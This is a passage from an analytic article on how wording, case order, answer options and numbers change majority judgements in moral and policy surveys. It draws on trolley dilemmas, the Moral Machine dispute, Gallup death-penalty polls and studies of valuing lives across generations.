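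Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that people feared looking callous if they recommended sacrificing someone. A simpler possible explanation is that saying an act is best, or that a person should do it, endorses it more strongly than saying it is not wrong, so someone can consistently accept the weaker claim without accepting the stronger one. But the researchers also cite an earlier trolley study in which more people said that someone should divert the trolley than said that diverting it was permissible, which neither explanation predicts. Seeing all six questions together may also have led some participants to draw distinctions they would not otherwise have drawn.

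The same participants judged three versions of their dilemma, which differed only in whether the act was legal, carried a four-year prison sentence, or had no stated legal status. On a seven-point scale, with higher numbers for harsher judgements, the averages were 3.35 for the legal act, 3.90 when the law was not mentioned, and 4.37 for the illegal act. Legal status affected judgements of "impermissible" nearly twice as much as any other judgement. People asked whether an act is "permissible" may therefore be partly answering a question about the law, so a pollster who wants a moral opinion has some reason to ask whether the act is wrong instead.

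### Which case comes first

Changing the order of two cases, unlike changing "wrong" to "should", leaves the wording of both questions the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave their academics Switch and one of two harsher cases. In Push, someone shoves a hiker wearing a heavy backpack in front of a runaway boxcar. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor and drops a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neither good nor bad.

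People who saw Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, on the "good" side of the scale. People who saw it second gave it 4.2, slightly on the "bad" side, a difference of *d* = 0.62. Ratings of the harsher cases changed less and in the opposite direction. The average fell from 4.8 to 4.3 for Drop and from 5.5 to 5.2 for Push when those cases came second instead of first. In all three cases, the average moved toward the rating of the case shown before it.

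Order also changed how many people saw a moral difference between the cases. The share who gave Drop and Switch the same rating was 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first. A researcher who used only one order could therefore report that most academics distinguish the two cases or that most do not, depending on the order chosen. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share giving equal ratings to Switch and the harsher case rose from 26% to 56%, though that comparison included only 99 people.

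The table adds results from smaller studies that Demaree-Cotton collected. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, so the five survive only because the trolley hits the person on the side track. The "milder" case is the one people find easier to accept, usually Switch.

| Judgement | Milder case first | Harsher case first | Effect on the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop and Switch are morally equal | 46% | 70% | Reversal |
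| Push and Switch are morally equal | 24% | 45% | None |
| One should not turn the trolley in Switch | 32% | 68% | Reversal |
| Turning the trolley in Switch is acceptable | 94% | 78% | None |
| Redirecting the trolley in Loop is not permissible | 34% | 56% | Reversal |
| One should not push the man in Footbridge | 76% | 80% | None |

The two results on turning the trolley in Switch seem to conflict. The reversal comes from a study by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel with only 25 people in each order, so the 36-point gap has a margin of error of about 26 points. Their participants also saw five cases in a row, which gave order more chance to affect their answers. Wording may have contributed too, since Wiegmann and colleagues asked what the person in the scenario should do, while Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello asked what was acceptable. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found that "should" can draw harsher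 answers. Approval in the study by Lanteri and colleagues started at 94%, so it could fall 16 points and still be a large majority.

Judgements of pushing the man changed little in either study. Order does not always affect even the more changeable cases. Petrinovich and O'Neill found that it affected answers when all the problems were of a single kind, but had no major effect in two other series of dilemmas. O'Hara and colleagues' trolley stories drew more disapproval when Footbridge came first (an average of 4.90, compared with 3.73 otherwise), but both averages were below the midpoint of 5.

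The order of cases also affected people's views on moral principles less than their judgements of cases. In an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the milder cases first, and 46% did after seeing the harsher ones first. They did not replicate this reversal in 2015, when the shares were 59% and 62%. The cases people saw may still have mattered, since 60% of non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Push and 50% did after seeing Drop, although both involve killing someone as a means to an end.

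### The order of legal cases

A trolley case is so unlikely that people may have no settled view of it. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) looked for the same order effect in more realistic cases, using five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all laypeople. Order matters especially in courts because later courts often follow earlier decisions. If the first of two similar cases influences the second, the law could come to depend on which case happened to be heard first.

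In the first study, 199 people in England and Wales took the role of a judge. A patient wanted to commit suicide in the hospital so that his organs could save two other people, and he and the hospital asked the court whether this would be lawful. Everyone decided two versions of the case in random order, one in which the patient had multiple sclerosis and one in which he had long-term depression.

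When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 61 of 98 people (62%) granted the application. When it came after the depression case, 39 of 101 (39%) did, so the majority reversed. The gap of nearly 24 points has a margin of error of about 14 points. A majority refused the depression application in both orders; 21% granted it when it came first and 9% when it came second.

The second study concerned sailors who killed and ate a crewmate while starving in a lifeboat. In the apprentice case, two senior sailors secretly agreed to kill the youngest member of the crew. In the captain case, all three drew lots, and the captain lost and accepted the result. Participants acted as jurors and decided whether the survivors were guilty. In the apprentice case, 71% said guilty when it came first and 82% when it followed the captain case. The second figure is further from the 37% to 48% who said guilty in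 the captain case. The change in verdicts could be due to chance, but participants also rated the defence of necessity much less reasonable when the apprentice case came second, at 36.2 out of 100 instead of 51.5.

The average ratings for the apprentice crossed the midpoint of the scale, but the majority verdict stayed the same. The two questions differed, since a juror can find a defence reasonable to argue and still reject it. Even so, an average that crosses the midpoint does not prove that majority opinion reversed, and this also applies to the Norwegian averages on chronic illness and the averages for Switch.

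Researchers have two main explanations for order effects. The consistency account is that people want their second decision to fit their first, perhaps to avoid seeming biased or careless. This explains why the multiple sclerosis case lost support after most people had refused the depression case, but not why judgments of the apprentice case moved away from judgments of the captain case. The salience account is that the first case draws attention to something people would otherwise overlook in the second. The fair lottery, for example, may have made the secret killing look worse, much as in Norway rejecting an extreme proposal on assisted dying made a milder one look more acceptable.

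The salience account can also explain why answers to one case change and answers to the other do not, a pattern Troop and Lagnado found throughout their studies. But when they tried other ways of drawing attention to the information the account treats as important, the effect did not appear. Which account is right affects how to interpret a majority. People's second answer may be better informed than one given in isolation if the first case reminds them of a relevant consideration, but not if they only want to look consistent. Participants had limited insight into the effect. After the lifeboat cases, 61% said the first case had not affected their response to the second.

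### The average effect across experiments

The disease problem became famous because its effect was dramatic, so it may not be typical. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. It included experiments that described the same moral choice positively to some people and negatively to others, such as in terms of lives saved or lives lost, and excluded those that changed the facts. The average effect in between-subjects experiments was *d* = 0.50.

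The original disease problem had a somewhat larger average effect than all other scenarios combined (0.55 against 0.46). Effects were similar for students and non-students, online and in person. Scenarios with no risk to human life averaged 0.43, not significantly below the 0.51 for those with such a risk. However, about 85% of the separate results came from the disease problem or close variants of it, so the overall average describes that kind of question much better than moral questions in general.

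Publication bias probably inflates the figure. Journals are more likely to publish a small experiment if it finds a large effect, and weak results may go unpublished. McDonald and colleagues found that small experiments reported larger effects than big ones, and that many results only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They corrected for this using trim-and-fill, a method that adds hypothetical missing results until small studies are spread evenly around the average. Adding 93 such results reduced the average to *d* = 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

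This correction assumes that the missing results exist. If small experiments found larger effects for another reason, such as stronger wording, then 0.22 is too low. But 0.50 is probably too high, given the cluster of barely significant results.

In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Framing effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where people met competing frames as they would in public debate. Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that citizens are more competent than some scholars believe. An ordinary poll question is more like the one-sided experiments, because the respondent usually hears a single wording and answers at once.

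### From an effect size to a majority

An effect size does not directly tell a pollster whether a majority is safe. To convert it, suppose that everyone leans towards or away from an option to some degree, and chooses it if the leaning is strong enough. If the leanings follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of π/√3, then moving everyone by *d* standard deviations changes the log-odds of choosing the option by

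*d* × π/√3 ≈ 1.81 × *d*.

The odds are the share who choose the option divided by the share who do not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For *d* = 0.22, the log-odds change by about 0.40, which divides the odds by about 1.49 in the less favourable frame. A 60% majority has odds of 1.5 (60 to 40), which would fall to about 1, or about 50% support. For *d* = 0.50, the divisor is about 2.48, and a 71% majority (odds of 2.45) would fall to about 50%.

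| Support in the more favourable frame | In the other frame, if *d* = 0.22 | In the other frame, if *d* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 33% |
| 60% | 50% | 38% |
| 65% | 55% | 43% |
| 71% | 62% | 50% |
| 80% | 73% | 62% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% |

A change of frame could overturn only majorities below about 60% based on the corrected average, but majorities up to about 71% based on the uncorrected one. Both thresholds apply to support measured in the more favourable frame. A pollster who has used only one wording may not know whether it was the more favourable one, and another wording could raise support instead of lowering it.

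These thresholds are averages over very different experiments, and particular questions can differ widely from them. McDonald and colleagues' estimate of the variation implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.32 between experiments. If these effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.50, most lie between about −0.1 and 1.1, from a slight effect in the opposite direction to more than twice the average.

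The original disease problem falls outside that range. Converted in the same way, its drop from 72% to 22% corresponds to a *d* of about 1.2, whereas the uncorrected average would predict a drop from 72% to about 51%. The gaps in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study of academics correspond to about 1.1 for philosophers and 1.0 for the others. Nearly 1,400 people answered, so a small sample cannot explain those effects. A pollster who relied on the average would have badly underestimated the risk to the 72% majority, and only a test of both wordings would have revealed it.

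## How the available answers change the majority

Researchers can change the majority opinion without changing the question, by changing the answers people may give. If only the response format changes, as when people rate two acts instead of choosing between them, a person with a settled opinion should reach the same verdict. Adding or removing an option can change even that person's answer, because it may be the option they prefer. The best-known dispute over a missing option concerns self-driving cars.

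### Two crashes to choose from

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each crash, one group of up to five characters dies if the car stays on course, and another group dies if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer and cannot answer that the car should treat both groups alike.

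A session has 13 crashes. One is entirely random, and the other 12 cover each of six contrasts twice: women and men, young and old, fit and less fit, high and low social status, humans and pets, and more and fewer lives. In these 12, the computer also randomly varies which group survives if the car does nothing, whether a group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

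To estimate how much weight visitors gave to each of these nine factors, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a method for working out the importance of single features from choices between options that differ in several. For age, the weight is

ΔP = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old).

The computer assigned the other features at random, so they were on average the same for young and old characters and cannot explain a difference in survival. The weight for age, which is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of survival, was 0.49. When a young group meets an old one, exactly one group survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Visitors therefore spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%.

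The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women, the fit and people of high status, though less strongly. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their visitors selected themselves and may not represent their countries. They noted that a German ethics commission had rejected any distinction by age, and they predicted a strong backlash if a car following that rule killed a child, but they did not say that lawmakers must follow public preferences.

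The weights don't measure how many people held each view. Visitors would have spared the young 74.5% of the time if 74.5% of them always did so and the rest always spared the old. The figure would be the same if 49% always spared the young and 51% ignored age, since those who ignored it would spare the young half the time by chance. The result is therefore compatible with a narrow majority for ignoring age.

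### Adding equal treatment

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested what happens when people can ask for equal treatment. They analysed answers from 2,352 people in Britain and the United States, in samples designed to resemble each country's population. Some people, selected at random, chose between two rules, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. Each of the eight questions covered one of the Moral Machine's factors, excluding the choice between humans and pets.

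When people could choose only between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose to save women. When they could also choose to treat the two equally, 97.9% did, so at most 2.1% chose to save women. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

Both majorities can come from the same opinion. Someone who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men last will choose equal treatment when it is available and saving women when the only alternative is saving men. The second choice shows only which of the two rules they dislike less. Because respondents were randomly assigned their answer options, at least 85.6% of people (87.7 + 97.9 − 100) would presumably have made both choices.

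Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made visitors choose between black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people want cars to choose victims by race.

In another of their studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, while the other's also depended on people's age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first car. They again had only two answers, so a forced choice can reveal a preference for equality, as long as one of the answers expresses it.

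### The reply from the Moral Machine team

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, concede that their visitors could not state a preference for equality, but argue that they could still act on one. The two outcomes of every crash differed in at least two ways, so someone who thought age irrelevant could have decided by something else, such as whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. If millions had done that, age would have been at the bottom of the list.

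The results for gender give this defence some support. The Moral Machine found only a weak preference for saving women, whereas 87.7% chose women when gender was the only difference in Bigman and Gray's question. Moral Machine visitors who thought gender irrelevant may well have decided by the other features. The defence is weaker on what people would choose if equal treatment were an option, because visitors who wanted it might still have leaned towards the young when it wasn't offered.

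Awad and colleagues also object to the wording of the added answer. The original two answers both mentioned that the car would kill someone, but "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" did not, which made it sound better. They suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as valid a description. That is doubtful, since a reader could take it to mean that the car kills both groups, but the added answer does hide the fact that someone dies.

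Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a study of 843 Americans, they reworded the equal-treatment answer to say that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But on jaywalking, 53.1% preferred to save people who obeyed the law, whereas equal treatment had been the most common answer in the original study.

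Awad and colleagues calculate that the rewording reduced "equal" answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The journal printed this as a fall "to 27%", evidently by mistake. The drop is large, but the wording may not have caused all of it. One study recruited people from Britain and the United States and the other used an American online panel, so the two groups could have differed in their views.

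The reply also presents data that the original Moral Machine paper had not analysed. After judging 13 crash scenarios, visitors could open a page with nine sliders and show how much each factor should matter. One slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could express equality by leaving the marker in the middle. The page had no text about killing or equal treatment. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, a total of 585,531 people.

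Slider answers matched four strong preferences from the crashes: for humans, for more lives, for the young and for pedestrians crossing legally. On four factors with weak effects in the crashes (gender, fitness, passengers or pedestrians, and swerving or staying on course), the most common slider position was equality. The two methods clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors had tended to spare high-status characters in the crashes but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the crashes exposed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

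The slider results are weaker evidence than they appear, because each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices just made, and that starting point could have anchored the answer. Analyzing only the sliders that people moved gave similar results, but the starting point could have influenced those too. Answers also spread along the whole line, so the most common position was not necessarily chosen by a majority.

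### What equal treatment could mean

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out that if a car must hit either a man or a woman, treating them equally does not determine which one it hits. They prefer the term "impartiality", meaning that a certain consideration, here the victims' personal characteristics, has no influence on the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for choosing a victim, but making the choice still requires another rule.

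A car could choose at random, alternate between staying on course and swerving, or always stay on course. All three rules are impartial, but if a woman is in the car's path and a man is where it would swerve, always staying on course kills the woman, while a random choice gives both the same chance of survival. If one option kills three people and the other kills one, a random choice gives the larger group no advantage.

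The researchers asked 102 people about three pairs of victims: a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each pair appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the added answer. People chose the rule 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. Answers varied more with the victims than with the rule. People chose an impartial rule 90% of the time for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% for age, where the other 59% of answers preferred saving the child.

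Age is therefore the factor on which the available answers matter most, as the table shows.

| Answers about age | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two crash outcomes | Awad and colleagues | Young spared about 74.5% of the time |
| Two rules, or "treat equally" | Bigman and Gray | 77.3% for equal treatment |
| Two rules, or a decision without considering personal features | Bigman and Gray | 61.1% for ignoring age |
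| Two victims, or a specific impartial rule | Paulo and colleagues | 41.2% for the impartial rule |
| Slider from young to old | Awad and colleagues | Most common answer favours the young |

Support for ignoring age fell as the added answer became more explicit about what the car would do. The studies used different samples, so the table does not measure the effect of the answers precisely. The last majority for saving the young is also uncertain, because the sample was only 102 people and the margin of error could be almost 10 points. But the difference between 77% and 41% is too large to be due to chance. By contrast, about 90% or more of respondents supported treating men and women equally whenever they could choose an explicit impartial answer.

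Paulo and colleagues suggest that the result for age differed because the answer named a rule. But the alternation answer also explicitly mentioned killing, so their experiment cannot separate a dislike of the rule from a dislike of that word. Either way, "equal treatment" is too vague for an engineer to know what people want the car to do.

### When a new option makes a new question

Adding equal treatment gave respondents three options instead of two. Something similar happens when a pollster asks about a policy without naming the alternative. In its standard question, Gallup asks whether people are in favour of the death penalty for a person convicted of murder. In October 2026, 49% of 1,200 American adults said yes and 45% said no (Miller, 2026, *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*). Support had not been below half since 1971 (Jones, 2026, *U.S.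 Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*). The fall from 52% a year earlier could be due to chance.

Gallup also occasionally asks whether the better penalty for murder is death or life imprisonment "with absolutely no possibility of parole". The figures below come from Jones and Saad's *October Wave 2* (2019).

| Date | In favour of the death penalty | Death penalty better | Life imprisonment better |
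|---|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | 67% | 54% | 42% |
| May 2006 | 65% | 47% | 48% |
| October 2010 | 64% | 49% | 46% |
| October 2019 | 56% | 36% | 60% |

In 2001, 2006 and 2010, Gallup asked each question of half a sample, and naming life imprisonment as an alternative lowered support for the death penalty by 13 to 18 points. The gap is larger than chance would explain, but the 47% and 49% support recorded with that option are too close to half to show that the death penalty had lost its majority. The reversal was clear in 2019, but that year's answers came from two separate October surveys of about 1,500 people each, so the 20-point gap is not a perfect measure of the wording's effect. If the effect is still between 13 and 20 points, about 29% to 36% of Americans would have chosen the death penalty over life imprisonment in October 2026.

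Respondents can produce these figures without being inconsistent. Someone may want the death penalty to be available for the worst murders but think life imprisonment is better in general. Others may favour the death penalty because they think murderers would otherwise be released, and change their answer when the question rules out parole. Which figure is relevant depends on the decision. For a legislature deciding whether to replace execution with life imprisonment without parole, the question that compares the two penalties is more useful than the standard question.

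Other polls give respondents different answers to choose from. Cerda (2026) reports in the Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* that 68% consider the death penalty morally justified for murder. YouGov's *How Americans feel about the death penalty* found that seven in ten would allow it in at least some cases involving murder. A person can give either of these answers and still think life imprisonment is the better punishment. Timing may also contribute to the difference between Pew's result and Gallup's 49%, because Pew published in August and Gallup began interviewing the day after a failed execution in Tennessee.

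Answer options that describe the same act can still pose different questions. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, researchers asked 240 people either whether an act was acceptable or whether they would do it. Closeness to the potential victim affected what people said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. For example, someone can believe that sacrificing a relative would be acceptable but know that they would refuse to do it.

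### An inferior third option

The option of equal treatment changed the answers because people wanted it. Under the principle that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, whether someone chooses A or B should not depend on a third option that they would reject. So adding an option that is plainly worse than an existing one should not change the answers.

Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested the principle with rescue plans after a natural disaster, using numbers from Wedell's older experiment on gambles. With one set of those numbers, plan A would have a 40% chance of saving 25 people and plan B a 30% chance of saving 33. The expected number saved is about the same (10 under A and 9.9 under B), so people have to decide whether a better chance of success matters more than saving more people.

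A third plan with a 40% chance of saving 22 people is worse than A, because it has the same chance of saving fewer people, but it is not worse than B in every respect. Adding this plan, called a decoy, makes people more likely to choose A, while adding a decoy that is clearly worse than B makes them more likely to choose B. This is called the attraction effect. Every version of the question offers A, B and a third plan, so the number of options cannot explain the change.

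The rescue plans produced nearly the same pattern as Wedell's gambles. In Wedell's experiment, people switched between A and B to follow the decoy in roughly 15% to 20% of the question pairs, and chose consistently in most of them. If a fifth of people switched this way, a decoy could overturn a majority of up to about 70%.

Hao and Lewis also found reversals in scenarios where some features had no numbers. The size of these reversals varied, partly because people ranked the features differently. An option the researchers considered inferior might not be inferior by a participant's own values, which would give that participant a legitimate reason to respond to it. Horvath and Wiegmann had earlier found that added options could also change choices in trolley cases, regardless of people's expertise in ethics.

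### Judging the same acts in another format

A change of format is hardest to defend as a reason for a new answer when the acts, the facts and the standard of judgement stay the same. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies of this kind with 719 people. Participants judged one act in which a person kills somebody directly to save many others, and another in which a person kills somebody indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save only a few.

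People generally judge indirect harm less harshly than direct harm. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (2021) reports replications with students in Hong Kong and online participants in the United States, with an effect of about *d* = 0.46. The larger number of lives saved favors the direct harm, so the comparison depends on how much weight people give each consideration.

An earlier poster from the project, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), reports ratings of a direct killing that saves 100 people and an indirect one that saves five, with higher numbers meaning more morally right. In separate evaluation, each participant rated only one kind of act, and the indirect killing averaged higher, at 1.32 against 0.13. In joint evaluation, participants saw both acts on the same page and rated each.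 The direct killing then averaged higher, at 0.59 against 0.50.

The order reversed, but the two joint ratings are practically equal, so the experiment establishes only that the indirect killing lost a lead of 1.19 points when people could compare the acts. Landy and colleagues report the reversal in further studies, including one in which the same people judged the acts both separately and together. Outside ethics, *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a replication with about 600 people, found that a difference between two candidates disappeared in joint evaluation but did not reverse. A likely reason for the change in the moral case is that "100 lives" means little without a smaller number to compare it with, whereas violence is shocking by itself.

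The remaining studies presented both acts together and varied the task. In the choice task, people said which act was more morally right. In the rating task, they scored each act, and the researchers checked which scored higher. In the matching task, people filled in a missing number of lives to make the acts equally right. For example, the question might say that the indirect killing saves five people and ask how many the direct killing would have to save. An answer of 40 implies that a direct killing that saves 100 people is better than the indirect one, while an answer of 300 implies that it is worse.

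| Task | Direct killing to save 100 judged better, different groups | Same comparison, students tested twice |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 60% | 54% |
| Rating | 53% | 52% |
| Matching | 92% and 93% | 86% |

The percentages in the table are average shares of the dilemma pairs each person judged. Landy and colleagues compared matching with choice and with rating in separate experiments, so the table has two results in one column. The students did matching and either choice or rating about two weeks apart. Changing the task did not move any average across 50%, so it did not reverse a majority in the sense used for polls, but it did turn a nearly even split into near-unanimity.

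In matching, people have to think in numbers, which probably makes the number of lives matter more to them. The method also assumes that some number would be enough. A person who believes that no number of lives could justify the killing cannot answer truthfully, and any figure they give may be counted as acceptance. The same problem arises when people set a minimum number of lives that would make a direct killing right. Participants' answers implied that saving 50 was enough in 93% of scenarios, but when simply asked whether it was right to kill one person to save 50, they said yes in only 67%.

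Landy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes construct moral judgements in the moment, in response to the task, as Zaller and Feldman argued for political opinions. People who put more trust in intuition were more likely to reverse their judgements, but the correlation was weak (0.24 in the poster's figures). The effect extends beyond killing to medical treatment. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked 500 people to compare a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. Participants favoured effectiveness more often in matching than in choice or rating.

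### Middle answers and "no opinion"

Offering a middle answer can remove a majority without changing the ratio of supporters to opponents. Suppose 55% of people support a rule and 45% oppose it when those are the only two answers. If a fifth of each side would choose a middle answer, offering one leaves 44% in favour and 36% against. The ratio is the same, but supporters are no longer a majority.

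A middle answer can be a real position, such as "about right" on government spending, or a way to avoid deciding. As with the 2014 welfare figures, a majority can also depend on whether the total includes people with no opinion. In Gallup's 1957 survey, as Jones and Saad report, 47% favoured the death penalty, 34% opposed it and 18% had no opinion, so 58% of those with an opinion were in favour. In October 2026, 49% of all respondents were in favour, but support would have been 52% if Gallup had counted only those who said yes or no.

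## Numbers in the question and respondents' skill with them

In 2002, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how strongly they supported a proposal to buy safety equipment for an airport. One group read that the equipment would save 150 lives, and another that it would save 98% of 150 lives. The second group supported the proposal more, even though 98% of 150 is only 147. On a scale from 0 (no support) to 20 (very strong support), average support was 13.6 in that group and 10.4 in the first.

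The usual explanation is that people have no standard for judging whether 150 lives is a lot for an airport to save, but they can see that 98% is close to the maximum of 100%. Being good at arithmetic doesn't help much with this, because each respondent saw only one description and had nothing to calculate. The way a question presents a quantity is therefore a separate matter from respondents' skill with numbers, though the two can combine.

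### The same lives in a larger crisis

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, held the number of lives saved constant and varied the number of people in danger. They told 162 students about Rwandan refugees who would die of a water-borne disease without clean water. A small country could send a plane with equipment that would keep about 1,500 patients alive each day. The plane would meet another 45% of the patients' need for water in a camp of 11,000 refugees, but only another 2% in a camp of 250,000.

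Students chose to send the plane to the small camp 93% of the time and to the large camp 59% of the time. A majority favored sending the plane in both cases, but the majority for the large camp was narrow, 34 points smaller than for the small camp.

Students might have had practical reasons to prefer the small camp. In a crowded camp, scarce water could cause a riot, or patients could catch the disease again. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues reply that these dangers would be worst in a large camp with hardly any clean water, yet students rated the plane's benefit lower in large camps than in small ones by just as much when the camps already had 93% of the water they needed.

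They call the effect psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses, since a candle is more noticeable in a dark room than in a bright one. In an earlier study they describe, the perceived size of a war grew with its death toll raised to the power of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large (9^0.32 ≈ 2.0). When the researchers gave the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so perceived size was almost proportional to the number of deaths. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, still holds that a life loses value when it is one of many in danger. Jenni and Loewenstein think something similar explains why people spend more to save an identified victim than an anonymous one, since with an identified victim it is often possible to save everyone at risk.

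In another of the refugee experiments, 54 students compared two programmes, each saving 4,500 refugees, with domestic projects on jobs and roads. On average, they slightly preferred the refugee programme when the refugees' camp was small and the domestic project when it was large. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) retested the work in *Numbing or sensitization?*. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three failed attempts at this experiment, all with an effect in the opposite direction, and classes the whole project's outcome as mixed. The size of a crisis may well affect answers, but pollsters can't assume in which direction.

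The last of the original experiments comes closest to a majority reversal. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students to imagine running a charity and to say how many lives a treatment for each of three diseases would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. The diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. For 65% of the students, the required number rose with the size of the disease, and their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% required the same number for all three.

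The students then learned what each treatment would achieve and ranked the three.

| Deaths per year | Lives the treatment would save | Median requirement of the 65% | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 10,000 (67%) | 9,000 | 25% |
| 160,000 | 15,000 (9%) | 60,000 | 10% |
| 290,000 | 20,000 (7%) | 100,000 | 65% |

Only the treatment for the smallest disease deserved the money by those medians, but 65% ranked the treatment for the largest disease first. The medians don't show how many individuals contradicted themselves. Some may have set a high requirement for the largest disease because they assumed $10 million could save more people where more were dying. Still, a charity that relied on the first task would probably have funded a different treatment from one that relied on the second.

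### What a future life is worth

Policies on pollution or nuclear waste can save lives long after the people who pay for them have died, so governments have wanted to know how much the public values those lives. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked American households to choose between two pollution programmes that cost the same. In one version, the first would save 100 lives now and the second would save 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question raised the number of later lives for people who had chosen the first programme and lowered it for people who had chosen the second.

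By varying the numbers at random, the researchers could estimate the point at which half the public would choose each programme. One life now was worth 2.3 lives in five years, six in 25 years and about 45 in 100 years. If *n* lives in *T* years are worth one life today, the annual discount rate is

*δ* = ln(*n*) / *T*,

which gives about 17% over five years, 7% over 25 years and just under 4% over 100 years.

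These estimates also show that changing the numbers in a question can reverse the majority even when every respondent is consistent. A pollster should find that most people prefer saving 100 lives now to saving 300 in 25 years, but prefer saving 1,000 in 25 years to saving 100 now. A report that "most people would rather save lives today" therefore means little unless it gives the numbers used in the question.

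Some respondents hardly reacted to the numbers. Even when the choice was between saving 100 lives now and 7,000 in a century, 47% chose the 100. Some of them may have valued future lives more than this choice suggests. In a survey of the Washington area, about 31% of those who always chose the present said that technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. A person who expects someone to find a cure can value a future life as highly as a present one and still choose to save lives now. Cropper and colleagues concede that people who mentioned technology may not have been answering the intended question, but add that they may have meant that future generations should take care of themselves.

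Shane Frederick, a decision-making researcher, tested this in 2003 by giving 401 people different versions of the question. Answers to many versions showed no preference for the present generation. When he asked about one death from pollution next year and one in 100 years, most people called them equally bad. Both deaths happen in that wording, so it leaves less room for hopes about technology.

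In *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) describe another of Frederick's questions, which asked respondents to choose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 in each of three generations. They asked nearly 10,000 British adults their own versions. Every policy in their life-saving questions would save six million people in total, and the policies differed only in how those lives were divided between generations.

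| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues: 100 lives now, or more lives in 25 years | Evenly split at about 600 later lives |
| Cropper and colleagues: 100 lives now, or more lives in 100 years | Evenly split at about 4,500 later lives |
| Frederick: one death next year and one in 100 years | Most say equally bad |
| Frederick: 300 lives in your generation, or 100 in each of three | 80% choose 100 in each |
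| Graham and colleagues: 3, 2 and 1 million lives in successive generations; 0, 3 and 3 million; or 2 million in each | 13%, 26% and 54% |
| Graham and colleagues: the same, but with 1, 2 and 3 million as the last option | 23%, 22% and 51% |

The British answers are hard to reconcile with any discounting of future lives. Suppose a respondent counts a life in the next generation as a fraction *d* of a life in their own, and a life in the generation after that as *d*². The policy that favours the respondent's generation is then worth 3 + 2*d* + *d*², and the equal policy 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*². The first is worth 1 − *d*² more, which is positive whenever *d* is less than 1, and it is also worth more than the other two policies. Anyone who discounted future lives even slightly, and considered nothing else, should have chosen it, but at most 23% did.

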